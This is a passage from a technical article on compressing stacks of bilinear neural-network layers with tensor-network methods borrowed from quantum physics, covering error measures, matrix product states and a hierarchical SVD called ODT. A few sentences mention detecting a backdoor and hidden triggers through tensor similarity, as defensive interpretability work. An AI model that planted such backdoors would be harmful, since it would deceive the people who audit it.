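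These experiments measured the error of one layer at a time. Kalle and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores how later layers change the error, and that they cannot guarantee the compressed network's accuracy without testing it. In preliminary experiments, though, the data-weighted error predicted accuracy far better than the Frobenius error did. *How Informative is the Approximation Error from Tensor Decomposition* (2023) made the same distinction between errors in a layer's weights and errors in its outputs, and noted that measuring output errors requires data and more computation.

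C fully determines the mean squared error in a linear layer, but not in a bilinear layer, because a bilinear layer uses the same input twice. For example, the error x₁² − x₂² is always zero if each input is randomly 1 or −1, but its mean square is 4 if the inputs are standard Gaussians, even though C is the identity in both cases.

Calculating the mean squared error exactly for degree n requires averages of products of 2n inputs, as Arjevani and colleagues show. For three layers with 256 inputs and a constant, there are 2.7 × 10²⁵ such averages, as many as a four-layer network has coefficients. There is no need to store them, because running both networks on the data and averaging the squared difference gives the same answer for that sample.

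However, error measured on a sample can miss real differences. If there are fewer points than coefficients, some non-zero polynomial is zero at every point in the sample. One bilinear layer with 256 inputs and a constant has 33,153 coefficients per output, and a normal dataset can have that many points. Three layers have 5.3 × 10¹⁴, so an error can be zero on every image in any real dataset and large elsewhere. Having enough points is not sufficient either, because the backdoored classifier had far fewer coefficients per digit than training images, and the change was still barely detectable from its outputs on clean images.

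The loss on data measures performance most directly, but it does not always rise and fall with the tensor error. Dooms and colleagues bound the relative Frobenius error of a compressed network and leave a bound on the loss to future work. As they removed more dimensions from their classifier, the loss dipped at around 90% before rising sharply. They are unsure why, and suggest that the removed dimensions held accidental patterns in the training data. An analyst who wants to explain the original network would count that change to the network as an error even though it improves the predictions.

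The measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Inputs it averages over | Calculation for deep stacks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Frobenius | Independent draws for each copy | Exact | Counts differences with no effect |
| Fully symmetrised Frobenius | Complex Gaussians | Sampling | Gives high-degree terms little weight |
| Gaussian | One real Gaussian input | Sampling | Extreme inputs dominate |
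| Data-weighted Frobenius | Independent draws from the data | Exact | Ignores higher-order correlations |
| Loss or squared error on data | Real inputs | Run the network | Misses behaviour outside the sample |

For compression, the two exact measures are the practical choices, and the data-weighted one is usually better for preserving performance. But it gives no weight to directions in which the data never vary, such as a corner pixel that is always black. Adding a small multiple of the identity to C gives them some weight. Whatever measure guides the compression, running the result on real data is still necessary, because no other measure predicts the loss reliably.

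### Should unnatural inputs count?

Researchers disagree about whether a measure should include inputs that would never occur in practice. One objection raised in online discussion is that tensor similarity ignores which inputs matter. Much of the measured difference between two language models could then come from how they respond to random strings. That information is of little use to someone studying how a model writes English, and a compression method that preserves it wastes capacity.

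The method's supporters reply that sensitivity to random strings is an advantage, because a backdoor's trigger could be one. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues add that a network can reorganise internally without changing its predictions on familiar data. Their definition of similarity also allows other weightings, so anyone who cares about a particular dataset can weight by its correlations.

The experiments described earlier support both sides: tensor similarity caught the backdoor, but it also counted weights that were irrelevant to the task.

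In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) take a position between the two, treating an explanation as faithful only relative to a chosen distance. Measuring that distance on natural data tests whether the explanation matches what the model normally does. Measuring it on data from interventions, in which a researcher changes something, tests whether the explanation has the causes right.

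People in this dispute also tend to treat two kinds of unnatural input as one. A random string is unlikely, but a user can type it, whereas most vectors that the Frobenius norm averages over do not correspond to any string. The two-layer language model from the tensor similarity experiments has 4,096 tokens, so only 4,096 of the infinitely many vectors in its 256-dimensional input space can appear at a given position. An auditor looking for hidden triggers has good reason to count random strings but no reason to count impossible vectors. Computing C from the embedding vectors of all tokens, with rare tokens weighted the same as common ones, requires no text and shifts the measure toward inputs that can occur.

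## Merging layers and compressing after each merge

Once the analyst has chosen an error measure, one way to compress the layers is to merge them into a single tensor one at a time, shrinking the result after each merge before it becomes too large to store. Physicists have used this method since the 1990s on quantum states, which also have exponentially many coefficients. It can be applied to bilinear layers too, but most of its guarantees no longer hold.

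### Storing a quantum state as a chain

Take n particles in a row, each with two possible states, such as a spin that points up or down. A quantum state assigns a coefficient to each of the 2ⁿ combinations, which for 50 particles means about 10¹⁵ numbers. A matrix product state replaces this table with two small matrices per particle, one for up and one for down. Multiplying one matrix from each particle gives the coefficient:

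```
c[s₁, s₂, …, sₙ] = A₁[s₁] A₂[s₂] ⋯ Aₙ[sₙ]
```

The first factor is a single row and the last a single column, so the product is a number. If the other matrices are χ × χ, where χ is the bond dimension, the chain for n particles holds about 2nχ² numbers, or a million for n = 50 and χ = 100. Numerical analysts call the same format a tensor train.

Suppose only the all-up and all-down combinations of particles have non-zero coefficients. Let every "up" matrix be diagonal with entries 1 and 0, and every "down" matrix be diagonal with entries 0 and 1. Any product that mixes the two is zero, so χ = 2 is enough for any number of particles.

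*The density-matrix renormalization group in the age of matrix product states* (Schollwöck, 2010) shows how to build a chain from any state by repeated singular value decomposition. Each decomposition splits the next particle off the remainder. Without truncation, the bond dimension in the middle of a chain of n particles can reach 2^(n/2), or 33 million for 50 particles. The format therefore saves memory only when a much smaller bond dimension is enough.

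Calculations also increase the bond dimension. Adding two states adds their bond dimensions, and applying an operation stored as a chain multiplies the state's bond dimension by the operation's. Physicists therefore reduce the bond dimension after each operation.

### Cutting a bond back

A bond divides the particles into a left and a right group. The coefficients form a matrix with one row for each combination on the left and one column for each on the right. The best truncation of the bond keeps the largest singular values of this matrix, but the matrix is far too large to write out.

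Canonical form makes the truncation possible. It uses the QR decomposition, which writes a matrix as a product QR, where the columns of Q are orthogonal unit vectors. A sweep from the left end decomposes the first tensor, keeps Q, multiplies R into the second tensor, and repeats this up to the chosen bond. A second sweep does the same from the right end. The tensors on each side then describe orthogonal unit vectors, and a single χ × χ matrix remains at the bond. Its singular values are exactly those of the huge matrix. Truncation discards the smallest singular values, and the sum of their squares is the discarded weight.

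To shrink every bond, one moves along the chain and truncates the bonds one at a time. As Schollwöck points out, each step works on tensors that earlier steps have already truncated, so the final chain is usually not the best approximation for its bond dimensions. An alternative is to fix all tensors except one, choose that tensor to minimise the distance to the original chain, and sweep back and forth until the distance stops falling. This usually improves the result but can stop at a local minimum. *Matrix product states represent ground states faithfully* bounds the squared error of the one-pass method by twice the sum of the discarded weights over all bonds.

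### What a bond can carry

To measure how strongly the two sides of a cut depend on each other, scale the squared singular values so that they sum to 1 and call them p₁, p₂ and so on. Their entropy is

```
S = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)
```

Physicists call this the entanglement entropy. It is zero when there is only one singular value. With χ singular values it is at most log₂ χ, which it reaches when they are all equal. A state with entropy S therefore needs a bond dimension of at least 2^S. The state with all particles up or all down has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for χ = 2.

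Steve White introduced the density-matrix renormalization group, the first successful method of this kind, in 1992. It works best for finding the ground state (the state of lowest energy) of particles in a row that interact only with near neighbours. Hastings explained much of this success in *An Area Law for One Dimensional Quantum Systems* (2007). If there is a gap between the lowest energy and the next, the entropy across any cut stays below a fixed limit however long the row is, and the approximation error falls as a power of the bond dimension. According to Schollwöck, bond dimensions of 100 to 1,000 often give results accurate to rounding error. On a two-dimensional grid, the entropy grows with the grid's width, so the bond dimension has to grow exponentially with the width. For a state with random coefficients, the entropy grows in proportion to the number of particles.

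Low entropy alone doesn't guarantee a good approximation. In *Entropy scaling and simulability by Matrix Product States*, Schuch, Wolf and colleagues (2007) constructed states with at most 4 bits of entropy across any cut that still need an exponentially large bond dimension. Each state consists of N² identical blocks. Almost all of a block's weight is in one simple term, and the remaining 1/N is spread evenly over 2^N terms. An approximation with a small bond dimension loses only that 1/N in each block, but the losses compound over N² blocks until almost nothing of the original state is left.

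The sum of the singular values gives a safer test. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are in descending order, the first χ of them are all at least as large as the next one, so the next one is at most their total divided by χ. Every discarded value is smaller still, which gives

```
                           (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)²
discarded share  ≤  ─────────────────────────
                      χ · (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)
```

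This inequality is one of a family of bounds in *Entropic measures of quantum information* (2026) that use Rényi entropies, variants of the entropy that can give small singular values more influence. *Tree tensor network states represent low-energy states faithfully* (2025) derives similar bounds for trees. The inequality holds for any matrix, so it applies to neural networks too.

The method breaks down when entanglement keeps growing. After a sudden change to a physical system, entanglement entropy can rise in proportion to time, so the bond dimension needed for a fixed accuracy rises exponentially. Schuch and colleagues prove this for a simple row of spins that all start in the same state. More computing power then helps only slightly, because each doubling of the bond dimension extends the simulation by the same short time.

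### Networks with loops

Cutting one bond of a chain or tree separates it into two parts, but a network with loops, such as a grid, stays connected through other bonds. A network with loops therefore has no canonical form in the sense above, and contracting it can produce intermediate tensors with very many indices.

Exact contraction is hard in general because it can count the solutions of a logical formula. Each variable becomes a tensor that is 1 when all its indices agree and 0 otherwise, and each condition becomes a tensor that is 1 for the combinations that satisfy it and 0 otherwise. Contracting the network then gives the number of solutions. Even finding the contraction order that needs the least computation is hard. *Hyper-optimized Quantum Lego Contraction Schedules* (2025) describes the heuristics in Cotengra, a widely used program. One heuristic repeatedly chooses the next pair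 of tensors by a greedy rule, and another splits the network into parts and plans each part separately. On many kinds of network, these searches reduced the computation by orders of magnitude compared with older methods.

When even the best order requires too much computation, one can compress bonds during the contraction. Gray and Chan (2022), in *Hyper-optimized approximate contraction of tensor networks with arbitrary geometry*, optimise the contraction order and the compression steps together to reduce both computation and error. Their method handled networks of many thousands of tensors and outperformed strategies that experts had designed by hand for particular grids. They also used it to study the point at which random networks become hard to contract. *Fermionic tensor network contraction for arbitrary geometries* (2024) explains that one can compress early or late, and that once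 this is chosen, the search only has to optimise the order. Late compression keeps more information available when the bond is compressed but needs more memory.

A stack of bilinear layers is a tree, and joining it to a second stack in the usual order creates no loops that the Gram recursion can't handle. Loops become a problem under full symmetrisation, which averages over every way of matching the input copies of one network with those of the other. Swaps within the tree's nodes change nothing, so n input copies have n!/2^(n−1) distinct matchings. This is 3 for two layers, 315 for three and 638,512,875 for four. The earlier example x₁²x₂², computed as a product of squares, has an overlap with itself of 1/2 for one of the three matchings and 0 for the other two, so its fully symmetrised squared norm is their average, 1/6. Computing the fully symmetrised distance this way is realistic for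 three layers, which require contracting up to 315 small networks with loops, but not for four.

### How fast merged layers grow

The most direct way to merge two bilinear layers is to multiply out their products. Each factor in the second layer is a combination of the first layer's r₁ products. Each of the second layer's r₂ products therefore expands into r₁² terms, and every term is a product of four linear functions of the input. Three layers give

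```
r₃ · r₂² · r₁⁴
```

terms. With a hidden size of 256 in every layer, there are 2²⁴ terms after two layers and 2⁵⁶ after three. Even the two-layer list is wasteful. Each term needs four vectors of 256 numbers, so the list holds 17 billion numbers, about 90 times as many as the polynomial for one output has coefficients.

Shortening this list is also difficult because a best approximation with a fixed number of terms may not exist. A closest chain with limited bond dimensions, however, always exists, because the set of such chains is closed, meaning that it contains all its limits, as Eigel, Miranda and colleagues (2025) point out in *Approximation and learning with compositional tensor trains*.

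One of the two ways to turn a bilinear stack into a chain is to give each copy of the input its own site. A three-layer stack then becomes a chain of eight sites with 256 values each. The tree limits the largest bond dimension. A cut between the third and fourth copies crosses two bonds of the tree, one joining the first pair of copies to the rest and one joining the third copy, so the matrix for that cut can have rank 256 × 256 = 65,536. In general, the largest bond dimension of the chain is at most the width raised to the power ⌈L/2⌉, where L is the number of layers.

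| Layers | Input copies | Product terms | Largest chain bond | Largest tree bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 256 | 256 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 65,536 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 65,536 | 256 |
| 6 | 64 | 5.2 × 10¹⁵¹ | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 256 |

These figures are for one output of a purely quadratic stack with width and hidden size 256. If the weights have no special structure, they reach the chain limits, and the exact three-layer chain takes 69 GB, while the tree takes 2.4 MB.

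A stack of width 256 can have at most 8 bits of entanglement across any tree bond, however deep the stack is. In the chain, this limit rises by 8 bits for every two layers, so the bond dimension can grow as the fourth power of the number of input copies. Physical chains without an energy gap also show power-law growth, but Schollwöck gives typical powers of only 1/3 or 1/6.

### One site for each input entry

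The other kind of chain has a site for each input entry, such as a pixel, and each site records the power of its entry. A linear function needs a bond dimension of only 2, because the bond only has to record whether a term's one entry has already appeared. Multiplying two functions multiplies their bond dimensions, since the new bond has to record the state of both. A product of n linear functions can therefore need a bond dimension of 2ⁿ.

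This form has two advantages over the other. Multiplying one small matrix per input entry gives any coefficient of the polynomial, whatever the degree. And if the site for each input scales its ath power by √(a!), then for a purely quadratic stack of degree n, the chain's squared norm is n! times the fully symmetrised squared norm. For x₁²x₂², the chain's squared norm is 2! · 2! = 4, and dividing by 4! gives 1/6 again. Truncating the chain therefore uses the norm that counts only differences in the function, which truncating the layered tree cannot do.

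The drawback is much larger bonds. Convy (2023), in *Interrogating the Tensor Network Regression Model*, found that even polynomials of low degree need impractically large bonds if their coefficients are arbitrary, and that almost all the terms responsible have inputs on both sides of the cut. For 256 inputs cut in half, a general polynomial needs a bond dimension of 130 at degree 2, 8,514 at degree 4, and about 12 million at degree 8. The 2ⁿ for a product of linear functions also fits the earlier result that reading coefficients can mean computing a permanent, since permanents would be easy to compute if the bonds always stayed small.

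The bond dimension also depends on the order of the inputs. Eigel and colleagues give the example of a sequence of random variables in which each depends directly only on the one before. If each link needs a bond dimension of 2, the whole chain also needs only 2 in the natural order. If all the odd-numbered variables come first and the even-numbered ones follow, the middle cut separates every linked pair, and with 16 variables the bond dimension can reach 2¹⁵ = 32,768. The entries of a learned embedding have no natural order, so an analyst would have to search for a good one. Eigel and colleagues propose leaving such functions as compositions of several chains and compressing each layer separately.

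If the bonds stay small, the chain makes other calculations feasible. Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, computed Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features by averaging over all subsets. Their method needs a number of evaluations proportional to the number of features, instead of one for every subset, and ran 25 to 1,000 times faster than a standard sampling method. They fitted their chains and trees to a model's predictions, so the results describe the model only as accurately as the fitted chains and trees do.

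### Merging from one output down

When the chain has one site per copy of the input, an analyst can start from a single output and merge the layers below it one at a time. That output is a quadratic form in the values y that enter the last layer, and its coefficient matrix C is a chain with two sites.

Before truncation, each site of C needs to be multiplied by the square root of G, the Gram matrix of the layers below, to correct for the sizes and overlaps of the polynomials that the y's stand for. The singular values of C itself don't reflect the sizes of these polynomials.

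The earlier two-layer example, with y₁ = x₁x₂, y₂ = x₁² − x₂² and z = y₁² − y₂², shows the difference. The matrix C is diagonal with entries 1 and −1, so its singular values are both 1 and give no reason to prefer either term. The Gram matrix found earlier is diagonal with entries 1/2 and 2, so weighting both sites changes the diagonal of C to 1/2 and −2. The squared singular values become 1/4 and 4, and their sum, 4.25, is the squared norm of the full tensor. Cutting the bond to one dimension keeps −y₂² and discards 0.25/4.25, or 6%, of the weight. Before the cut, the bond's entropy was 0.32 bits, well below the 1-bit maximum for its dimension. At the input (2, 1), the true output is −5 and the approximation gives −9, so discarding a small weight again allows a large error at one input.

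For more layers the procedure is:

1. Run the Gram recursion from the input upwards and store G at every level.
2. Write the chosen output as a chain over the inputs of the last layer.
3. Multiply every site by the square root of that level's G, put the chain in canonical form, truncate each bond to χ, and undo the weighting.
4. Replace each site with the two inputs of the layer below, and split each enlarged tensor in two.
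5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the sites are copies of the network's input, then truncate once more.

Step 4 is where the bonds grow. If A is one tensor of the chain, with bond indices α and β, merging the layer with interaction tensor B gives

```
M[(α,i),(j,β)] = sum over k of  A[α,k,β] B[k,i,j]
```

A singular value decomposition of M separates i from j. The new bond between them can have dimension up to χh, while the old bonds keep their size. Physicists use the same step to simulate how systems of particles change over time, where an operation on two neighbouring particles enlarges the bond between them.

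With this weighting, each cut's discarded weight equals the squared error it causes in the final layer-wise tensor, not just in the intermediate chain. Since every cut is measured on the same scale, the total error is at most the sum of the individual errors. With the data-weighted Gram recursion, the same procedure controls the data-weighted error.

For h = 256 and χ = 100, M is a 25,600 × 25,600 matrix and takes 2.6 GB. A full decomposition needs roughly 10¹⁴ operations. Six layers require 62 such decompositions, which a GPU that performs 10¹³ operations per second could finish in well under an hour. The resulting chain has 64 sites and takes 0.66 GB, which is far less than the exact tensor but about 140 times as much as the original six layers. Twelve layers would give 4,096 sites and 42 GB.

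### Merging from the input up

The analyst can also start at the bottom, merge the first two layers, truncate, and add the third. All outputs of each level then stay available, so one calculation covers every output of the network. In a chain, however, merging two copies leaves the output index in the middle. Moving it to the end, where the next layer can attach, increases the dimension of every bond along the way by a factor of up to h.

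A more serious problem is that the truncation ignores the layers above. Suppose the first layer computes y₁ = x₁² and y₂ = 0.1x₂², and the second computes y₁² + 100y₂², which equals x₁⁴ + x₂⁴. After the first layer, y₂ holds only 1% of the squared norm, but discarding it removes half the squared norm of the final result. Working from the output down avoids this, because the weighted matrix has two equal singular values.

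Schollwöck describes the same choice in quantum simulation, where one can carry the state forward in time or carry the measured quantity backward to the initial state. The forward calculation uses its limited bond dimension on details that may not matter for the measurement. The backward calculation keeps only what is relevant to the measurement, but has to start again for each new quantity. Schollwöck reports that the backward calculation can reach substantially longer times for simple quantities, but gives no general rule.

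A classifier with ten classes needs only ten runs from the output down, or one run that carries an extra index with ten values. A language model has thousands of possible output tokens, so the analyst would choose a few output directions instead.

The network's own tree avoids the growth in either direction, because adding a layer makes no bond larger. The chain with one site per input copy loses this compact structure, and the analyst then has to truncate just to reverse the growth that the chain introduced. The chain's main advantage is that there is a lot of well-tested software for it. It is usually better to keep the layers separate and shrink the bonds between them directly. Merging is more useful after that step. If only 16 input directions remain, a purely quadratic three-layer stack has 490,314 coefficients per output, few enough to write out the merged polynomial without further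 truncation.

### Where the analogy with physics fails

Hastings's theorem assumes short-range interactions and an energy gap. Trained networks have no known counterpart to either, so no theorem guarantees that their singular values fall quickly. Hamreras, Singh and Orús (2025), in *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability*, argue that small bond dimensions are reasonable to expect because real data are highly structured and trained weights should reflect that structure. Convy found some evidence of such structure in data. In two collections of small images, the information a patch of pixels shares with its surroundings grew with the patch's boundary, as entanglement does in ground states. Neither the argument nor Convy's finding establishes how quickly the singular values of a particular trained network will fall.

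An analyst has to measure a trained layer's singular values, and a random matrix is a useful comparison. For a symmetric 256 × 256 matrix of independent random numbers, about 200 of the 256 singular values are needed to keep 99% of the squared norm. A trained layer that needs nearly as many has little structure that can be exploited by truncation.

The size of a quantum state also stays fixed, because its squared coefficients are probabilities that sum to 1 and physical change over time preserves that sum. An early truncation error therefore keeps its size through later steps. A small discarded weight also guarantees a small error in the probabilities of every measurement. A bilinear layer has neither property. It can enlarge an error, as in the example with y₂, or cancel most of the correct result and leave the error in place. The discarded weight bounds the output error only through the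 factor ‖x‖ⁿ from the previous section.

Finally, the tree reuses its layers, so the first layer of a six-layer stack appears 32 times. The procedure from the output down truncates each part of the chain separately, so the copies stop being identical. The result is no longer a stack of bilinear layers, and its storage doubles with each layer. The analyst could require the copies to stay identical, but then each change to the first layer enters the tensor 32 times, and small losses can compound as they did in the blocks of Schuch and colleagues. Improving one tensor at a time also becomes harder. Each step of that method is an ordinary least-squares problem because the approximation is linear in the tensor that changes. With 32 identical copies, the approximation is a polynomial of degree 32 in the first layer's interaction tensor, so a single least-squares step no longer finds the best replacement.

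## Narrowing the connections between layers

An analyst can keep the tree of separate layers and reduce the number of values that pass along each bond between them, so no bond grows. This requires ranking the directions on each bond by their effect on the whole network, because a layer can produce large values that later layers barely use. In a tree, one pass from the input up and another from the output down give this ranking.

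### The hierarchical singular value decomposition

Numerical analysts developed the method for tables with many indices, such as the solutions of an equation for every combination of its parameters. They split the indices into two groups and keep splitting each group in two until every group contains one index. The result, called the hierarchical Tucker format, is a binary tree with a small three-index tensor at each branching point. A stack of bilinear layers has the same tree structure, with one index for each copy of the input. *A literature survey of low-rank tensor approximation techniques* (2013) notes that splitting off one index at a time instead gives a variant of the tensor train.

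As in a chain, cutting a bond of the tree leaves two parts, and the singular values of the matrix between them rank the bond's directions by how much they contribute to the full tensor. *Tensor completion in hierarchical tensor representations* (2014) explains that one can then decompose each part separately in the same way. Grasedyck defined this decomposition in *Hierarchical Singular Value Decomposition of Tensors* (2009) and proved that its properties resemble those of the matrix version. It is the ordinary singular value decomposition when the tensor has only two indices, but with more indices, truncation gives an almost best approximation instead of the best one.

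The small stored tensors are again enough to find the singular values. *Distributed Hierarchical SVD in the Hierarchical Tucker Format* (Grasedyck and Löbbert, 2017) describes the procedure in detail. Dooms and colleagues adapted it to bilinear stacks in 2025, crediting Grasedyck and earlier work by Oseledets and Tyrtyshnikov. They called their version ODT, short for orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation.

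### The ODT algorithm

ODT starts from a converted network, with biases absorbed and each layer's interaction tensor B symmetrised.

**Orthogonalisation** runs from the input up. Flatten B into a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, so that it is h × h². The RQ decomposition writes this matrix as KQ, where K is a triangular h × h matrix and the rows of Q are orthogonal unit vectors. (Most texts call the triangular matrix R, but here R is already one of the layer's own matrices.) Q replaces the layer, and K moves into the next layer. Since that layer uses every value twice, K has to enter both of its inputs:

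```
new B[m,k,l] = sum over p, q of  B[m,p,q] K[p,k] K[q,l]
```

The same step then applies to this enlarged layer, and then to each layer above it. The first K comes from the embedding matrix, and the last one ends up in the output matrix. The network still computes the same function.

After this pass, the values on each bond have orthonormal coefficient tables. To see why, suppose this holds for the values entering a layer. The inner product of two outer products is the product of the separate inner products, so the tables for all pairs of inputs are also orthonormal. The rows of Q combine these pairs with orthonormal coefficients, so the resulting tables are orthonormal too.

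**Diagonalisation** runs from the output down. Since the values on a bond now all have the same size and no overlap, their importance depends only on how the rest of the network uses them. An h × h Gram matrix H records this. Its entry H[j,j'] is the inner product between the rest of the network's tensor for value j and its tensor for value j'. At the output, H is UᵀU, where U is the output matrix including the last K. Each layer then passes H down:

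```
new H[j,j'] = sum over k, k', l of  Q[k,j,l] H[k,k'] Q[k',j',l]
```

The index l belongs to the layer's other input and appears only once in the sum because the tables on that input are orthonormal. The eigenvectors of H are the directions to rank, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of the huge matrix for that bond. At every bond, the eigenvalues sum to the squared norm of the whole tensor.

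Truncation keeps the leading eigenvectors at each bond as the columns of a matrix V. The layer below the bond outputs only its components along these columns, and the layer above receives only those components at both inputs. The truncation error, measured in the Frobenius norm, stays below a limit that depends on the discarded weights.

Grasedyck and Löbbert point out that the directions for every bond have to be calculated before any bond is truncated, because truncation can destroy the orthogonality that the calculation depends on. For example, if one output of a layer is 0.6q₁² + 0.8q₂², which has norm 1, and truncation removes q₁, the remaining 0.8q₂² has norm 0.8. The truncated network does not keep its orthonormal form in general, although Dooms and colleagues write that it does. An analyst who wants to truncate the network a second time, or read singular values from it, has to orthogonalise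 it again first.

ODT treats the constant coordinate like any other. Both passes can mix it with other values, so it may no longer equal 1 after every layer, and the earlier check on the constant does not apply. In the house-number classifier, the constant happened to stay separate.

### A two-layer example

Take two inputs and a first layer that computes

```
y₁ = 10 x₁x₂
y₂ = x₁²
```

followed by a second layer that computes

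```
z = 0.001 y₁² + y₂²  =  0.1 x₁²x₂² + x₁⁴
```

Suppose we want to keep only one direction on the bond between them. Flattening the first layer's symmetric interaction matrices gives

```
y₁:  (0, 5, 5, 0)     norm √50 = 7.07
y₂:  (1, 0, 0, 0)     norm 1
```

The two rows are orthogonal, so the layer's singular values are 7.07 and 1. y₁ is about seven times as important as y₂ if we judge by the first layer alone.

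For these rows, K is diagonal with entries 7.07 and 1. Dividing it out leaves q₁ = √2 x₁x₂ and q₂ = x₁², whose tables both have norm 1. Moving K into both inputs of the second layer multiplies the coefficient of the first square by 7.07² = 50:

```
z = 0.001 (7.07 q₁)² + q₂²  =  0.05 q₁² + q₂²
```

The second layer's matrix is now diagonal with entries 0.05 and 1. With a single output, H is the square of this matrix, so H has eigenvalues 0.0025 and 1, and the singular values are their square roots, 0.05 and 1. For the whole network, y₂ therefore ranks first, with a singular value 20 times the other.

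The squared norm of the full tensor is 1.0025. Dropping y₁ leaves x₁⁴, with an error of 0.05/√1.0025, or 5% of the norm. Dropping y₂ leaves 0.1x₁²x₂², with an error of 99.9%. An analyst who relied on the first layer's own singular values would have dropped y₂.

Layer-by-layer rankings also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. If we divide y₁ by 100 and multiply its coefficient in the second layer by 10,000, the function stays the same, but the first layer's singular values become 0.07 and 1, which reverses their ranking. The whole-network singular values are still 0.05 and 1. Any invertible change of coordinates on the bond, if the second layer compensates for it, also preserves the function and the whole-network singular values but can change the local ranking. Nothing in training favors coordinates in which the local ranking is right.

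In practice the difference can be large. Dooms and colleagues compared the two rankings in their house-number classifier using an effective dimension, which gives little weight to small singular values. The layer-by-layer ranking gave between 83 and 229 effective dimensions per bond, while the whole-network ranking gave between 2 and 13.

However, the whole-network ranking still depends on the error measure. At the input (1, 10), the example's output is 11, but the approximation x₁⁴ gives only 1. If x₂ is typically ten times as large as x₁, many real inputs will be like this. The data-weighted norm accounts for this by starting from the matrix C of average input products, which here is diagonal with entries 1 and 100 if the inputs are uncorrelated. The weighted norm of y₁ is then √5000 instead of √50, the second layer becomes 5q₁² + q₂², and y₁ now ranks first. Dooms and colleagues used the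 unweighted norm and listed using data in the decomposition as ongoing work.

### One calculation for all copies

In a general hierarchical Tucker tree, every node has its own tensor. A tree with d indices has 2d − 1 nodes, counting the leaves. Grasedyck and Löbbert gave each node its own processor, so that all processors at one level could work at the same time. The running time then grew with the number of levels, which is the logarithm of d.

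A bilinear stack gets the same saving on one processor, because all nodes at a level are copies of one layer and ODT handles each layer only once. The upward pass reuses its results as a forward pass does. For the downward pass to reuse results, the layers must also be symmetrised. The top node is then symmetric in its two inputs, so the two bonds below it have the same H. The two nodes at the next level have the same tensor and receive the same H from above, so the four bonds below them also share one H. This continues down to the input.

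Without symmetrisation, the copies would rank the values differently. Suppose the top layer computes y₁y₂ by taking y₁ from its left input and y₂ from its right. The left bond would need only y₁ and the right bond only y₂, so no single ranking would suit both. Symmetrisation makes y₁ and y₂ equally important on both bonds, so both values have to stay.

Using the same V for every copy also keeps the result a stack of bilinear layers, unlike the chain in the previous section. But each cut applies to every copy of the bond, so small errors can add up.

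The singular values at a bond are exact for a cut at a single position. Repeating the cut everywhere gives a good approximation, but another shared set of directions may give a slightly better one. In networks with loops, even the ranking is no longer exact, but according to *A gentle introduction to tensor networks*, the same calculation can still give meaningful results.

### What it costs

Each layer takes roughly 10h⁴ multiplications. Some of these go into decomposing the h × h² matrix. The rest go into contracting h × h matrices with the interaction tensor, twice to move K upwards, twice to update H and up to three times to incorporate the eigenvectors.

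The table compares ODT, which stores every interaction tensor in full, with a version that keeps L, R and D separate. It assumes a hidden size of 4h, 4 bytes per number and a GPU that performs 10¹³ multiplications per second.

| Width | Full tensor, per layer | Time per layer | L, R and D, per layer | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 67 MB | 4 ms | 3 MB | 0.3 ms |
| 768 | 1.8 GB | 0.35 s | 28 MB | 9 ms |
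| 4,096 | 275 GB | 5 min | 0.8 GB | 1.4 s |

At a width of 256, either version needs very little memory or compute. At 768, the full tensors of twelve layers take 22 GB, which fits on one large GPU. At 4,096, a typical width for a language model with several billion parameters, a single layer's tensor does not fit on one GPU, although the computation would take only minutes.

These times are rough estimates. In Grasedyck and Löbbert's tests, orthogonalisation took time closer to the third power of the bond dimension than the fourth, perhaps because of optimisations in the linear algebra library. But GPUs usually run matrix decompositions less efficiently than matrix products.

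### Keeping L, R and D separate

The version that needs less compute replaces the RQ decomposition with the Gram recursion that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use to compare networks. Comparing a network with itself gives a Gram matrix G at every bond. ODT rescales the layers until every G is the identity. One can instead leave the layers unchanged and account for G in the downward pass.

Let G be the Gram matrix at a layer's input, and let LL = LGLᵀ, RR = RGRᵀ, LR = LGRᵀ and RL = RGLᵀ, as in the upward recursion. If H is the matrix at the layer's output, then the matrix at its input is

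```
W = Dᵀ H D

new H = ¼ ( Lᵀ(W * RR)L + Lᵀ(W * RL)R
          + Rᵀ(W * LR)L + Rᵀ(W * LL)R )
```

The four terms come from symmetrising the layer. Each copy of the layer in the product can connect to the chosen bond through L or through R. The other factor then connects to the other input, where G replaces the single sum over l. At the top, H is the identity if all outputs count equally, or uuᵀ for a single output direction u. The largest arrays are r × r, where r is the hidden size. At width 4,096 and hidden size 16,384, each takes about 1.1 GB.

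The squared singular values at a bond are the eigenvalues of GH. In the example, G is diagonal with entries 50 and 1. The second layer uses y₁ with a coefficient of 0.001, so H is diagonal with entries 0.001² × 50 = 0.00005 and 1. GH is therefore diagonal with entries 0.0025 and 1, as before.

To truncate, one takes the leading eigenvectors V of the symmetric matrix √G H √G, with their eigenvalues in a diagonal matrix Λ. The matrices on either side of the bond become

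```
layer above:   L → L √G V        R → R √G V
layer below:   D → Λ⁻¹ Vᵀ √G H D
```

The method divides only by the eigenvalues that the analyst keeps, so directions with tiny singular values cause no problems. As in ODT, every G and H must be computed from the original network, before any truncation.

The diagonal entries of GH sum to the squared norm of the full tensor at every bond. If the sums differ between bonds, the code contains a mistake. Keeping all the directions should also reproduce the original outputs to within rounding error.

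Gram matrices contain squared singular values, which reduces precision. A singular value 10⁻⁸ times the largest becomes 10⁻¹⁶ times the largest when squared, which is about the limit of 64-bit arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, a singular value reaches the limit at about 3 × 10⁻⁴ times the largest, before squaring. ODT's downward pass has the same weakness, but its upward pass avoids it by using the RQ decomposition. With 64-bit numbers, the loss doesn't matter to an analyst who discards everything below 1%.

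The factored version narrows the bonds but doesn't change the hidden size. With 16 directions on each side and a hidden size of 256, a layer has 3 × 256 × 16 = 12,288 weights. Its symmetric interaction tensor has only 16 × 136 = 2,176 different entries, since 16 inputs form 136 unordered pairs, counting each input paired with itself. When the bonds are this narrow, each layer's full tensor therefore takes less space than its factors and is easier to read.

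### Directions that have no effect

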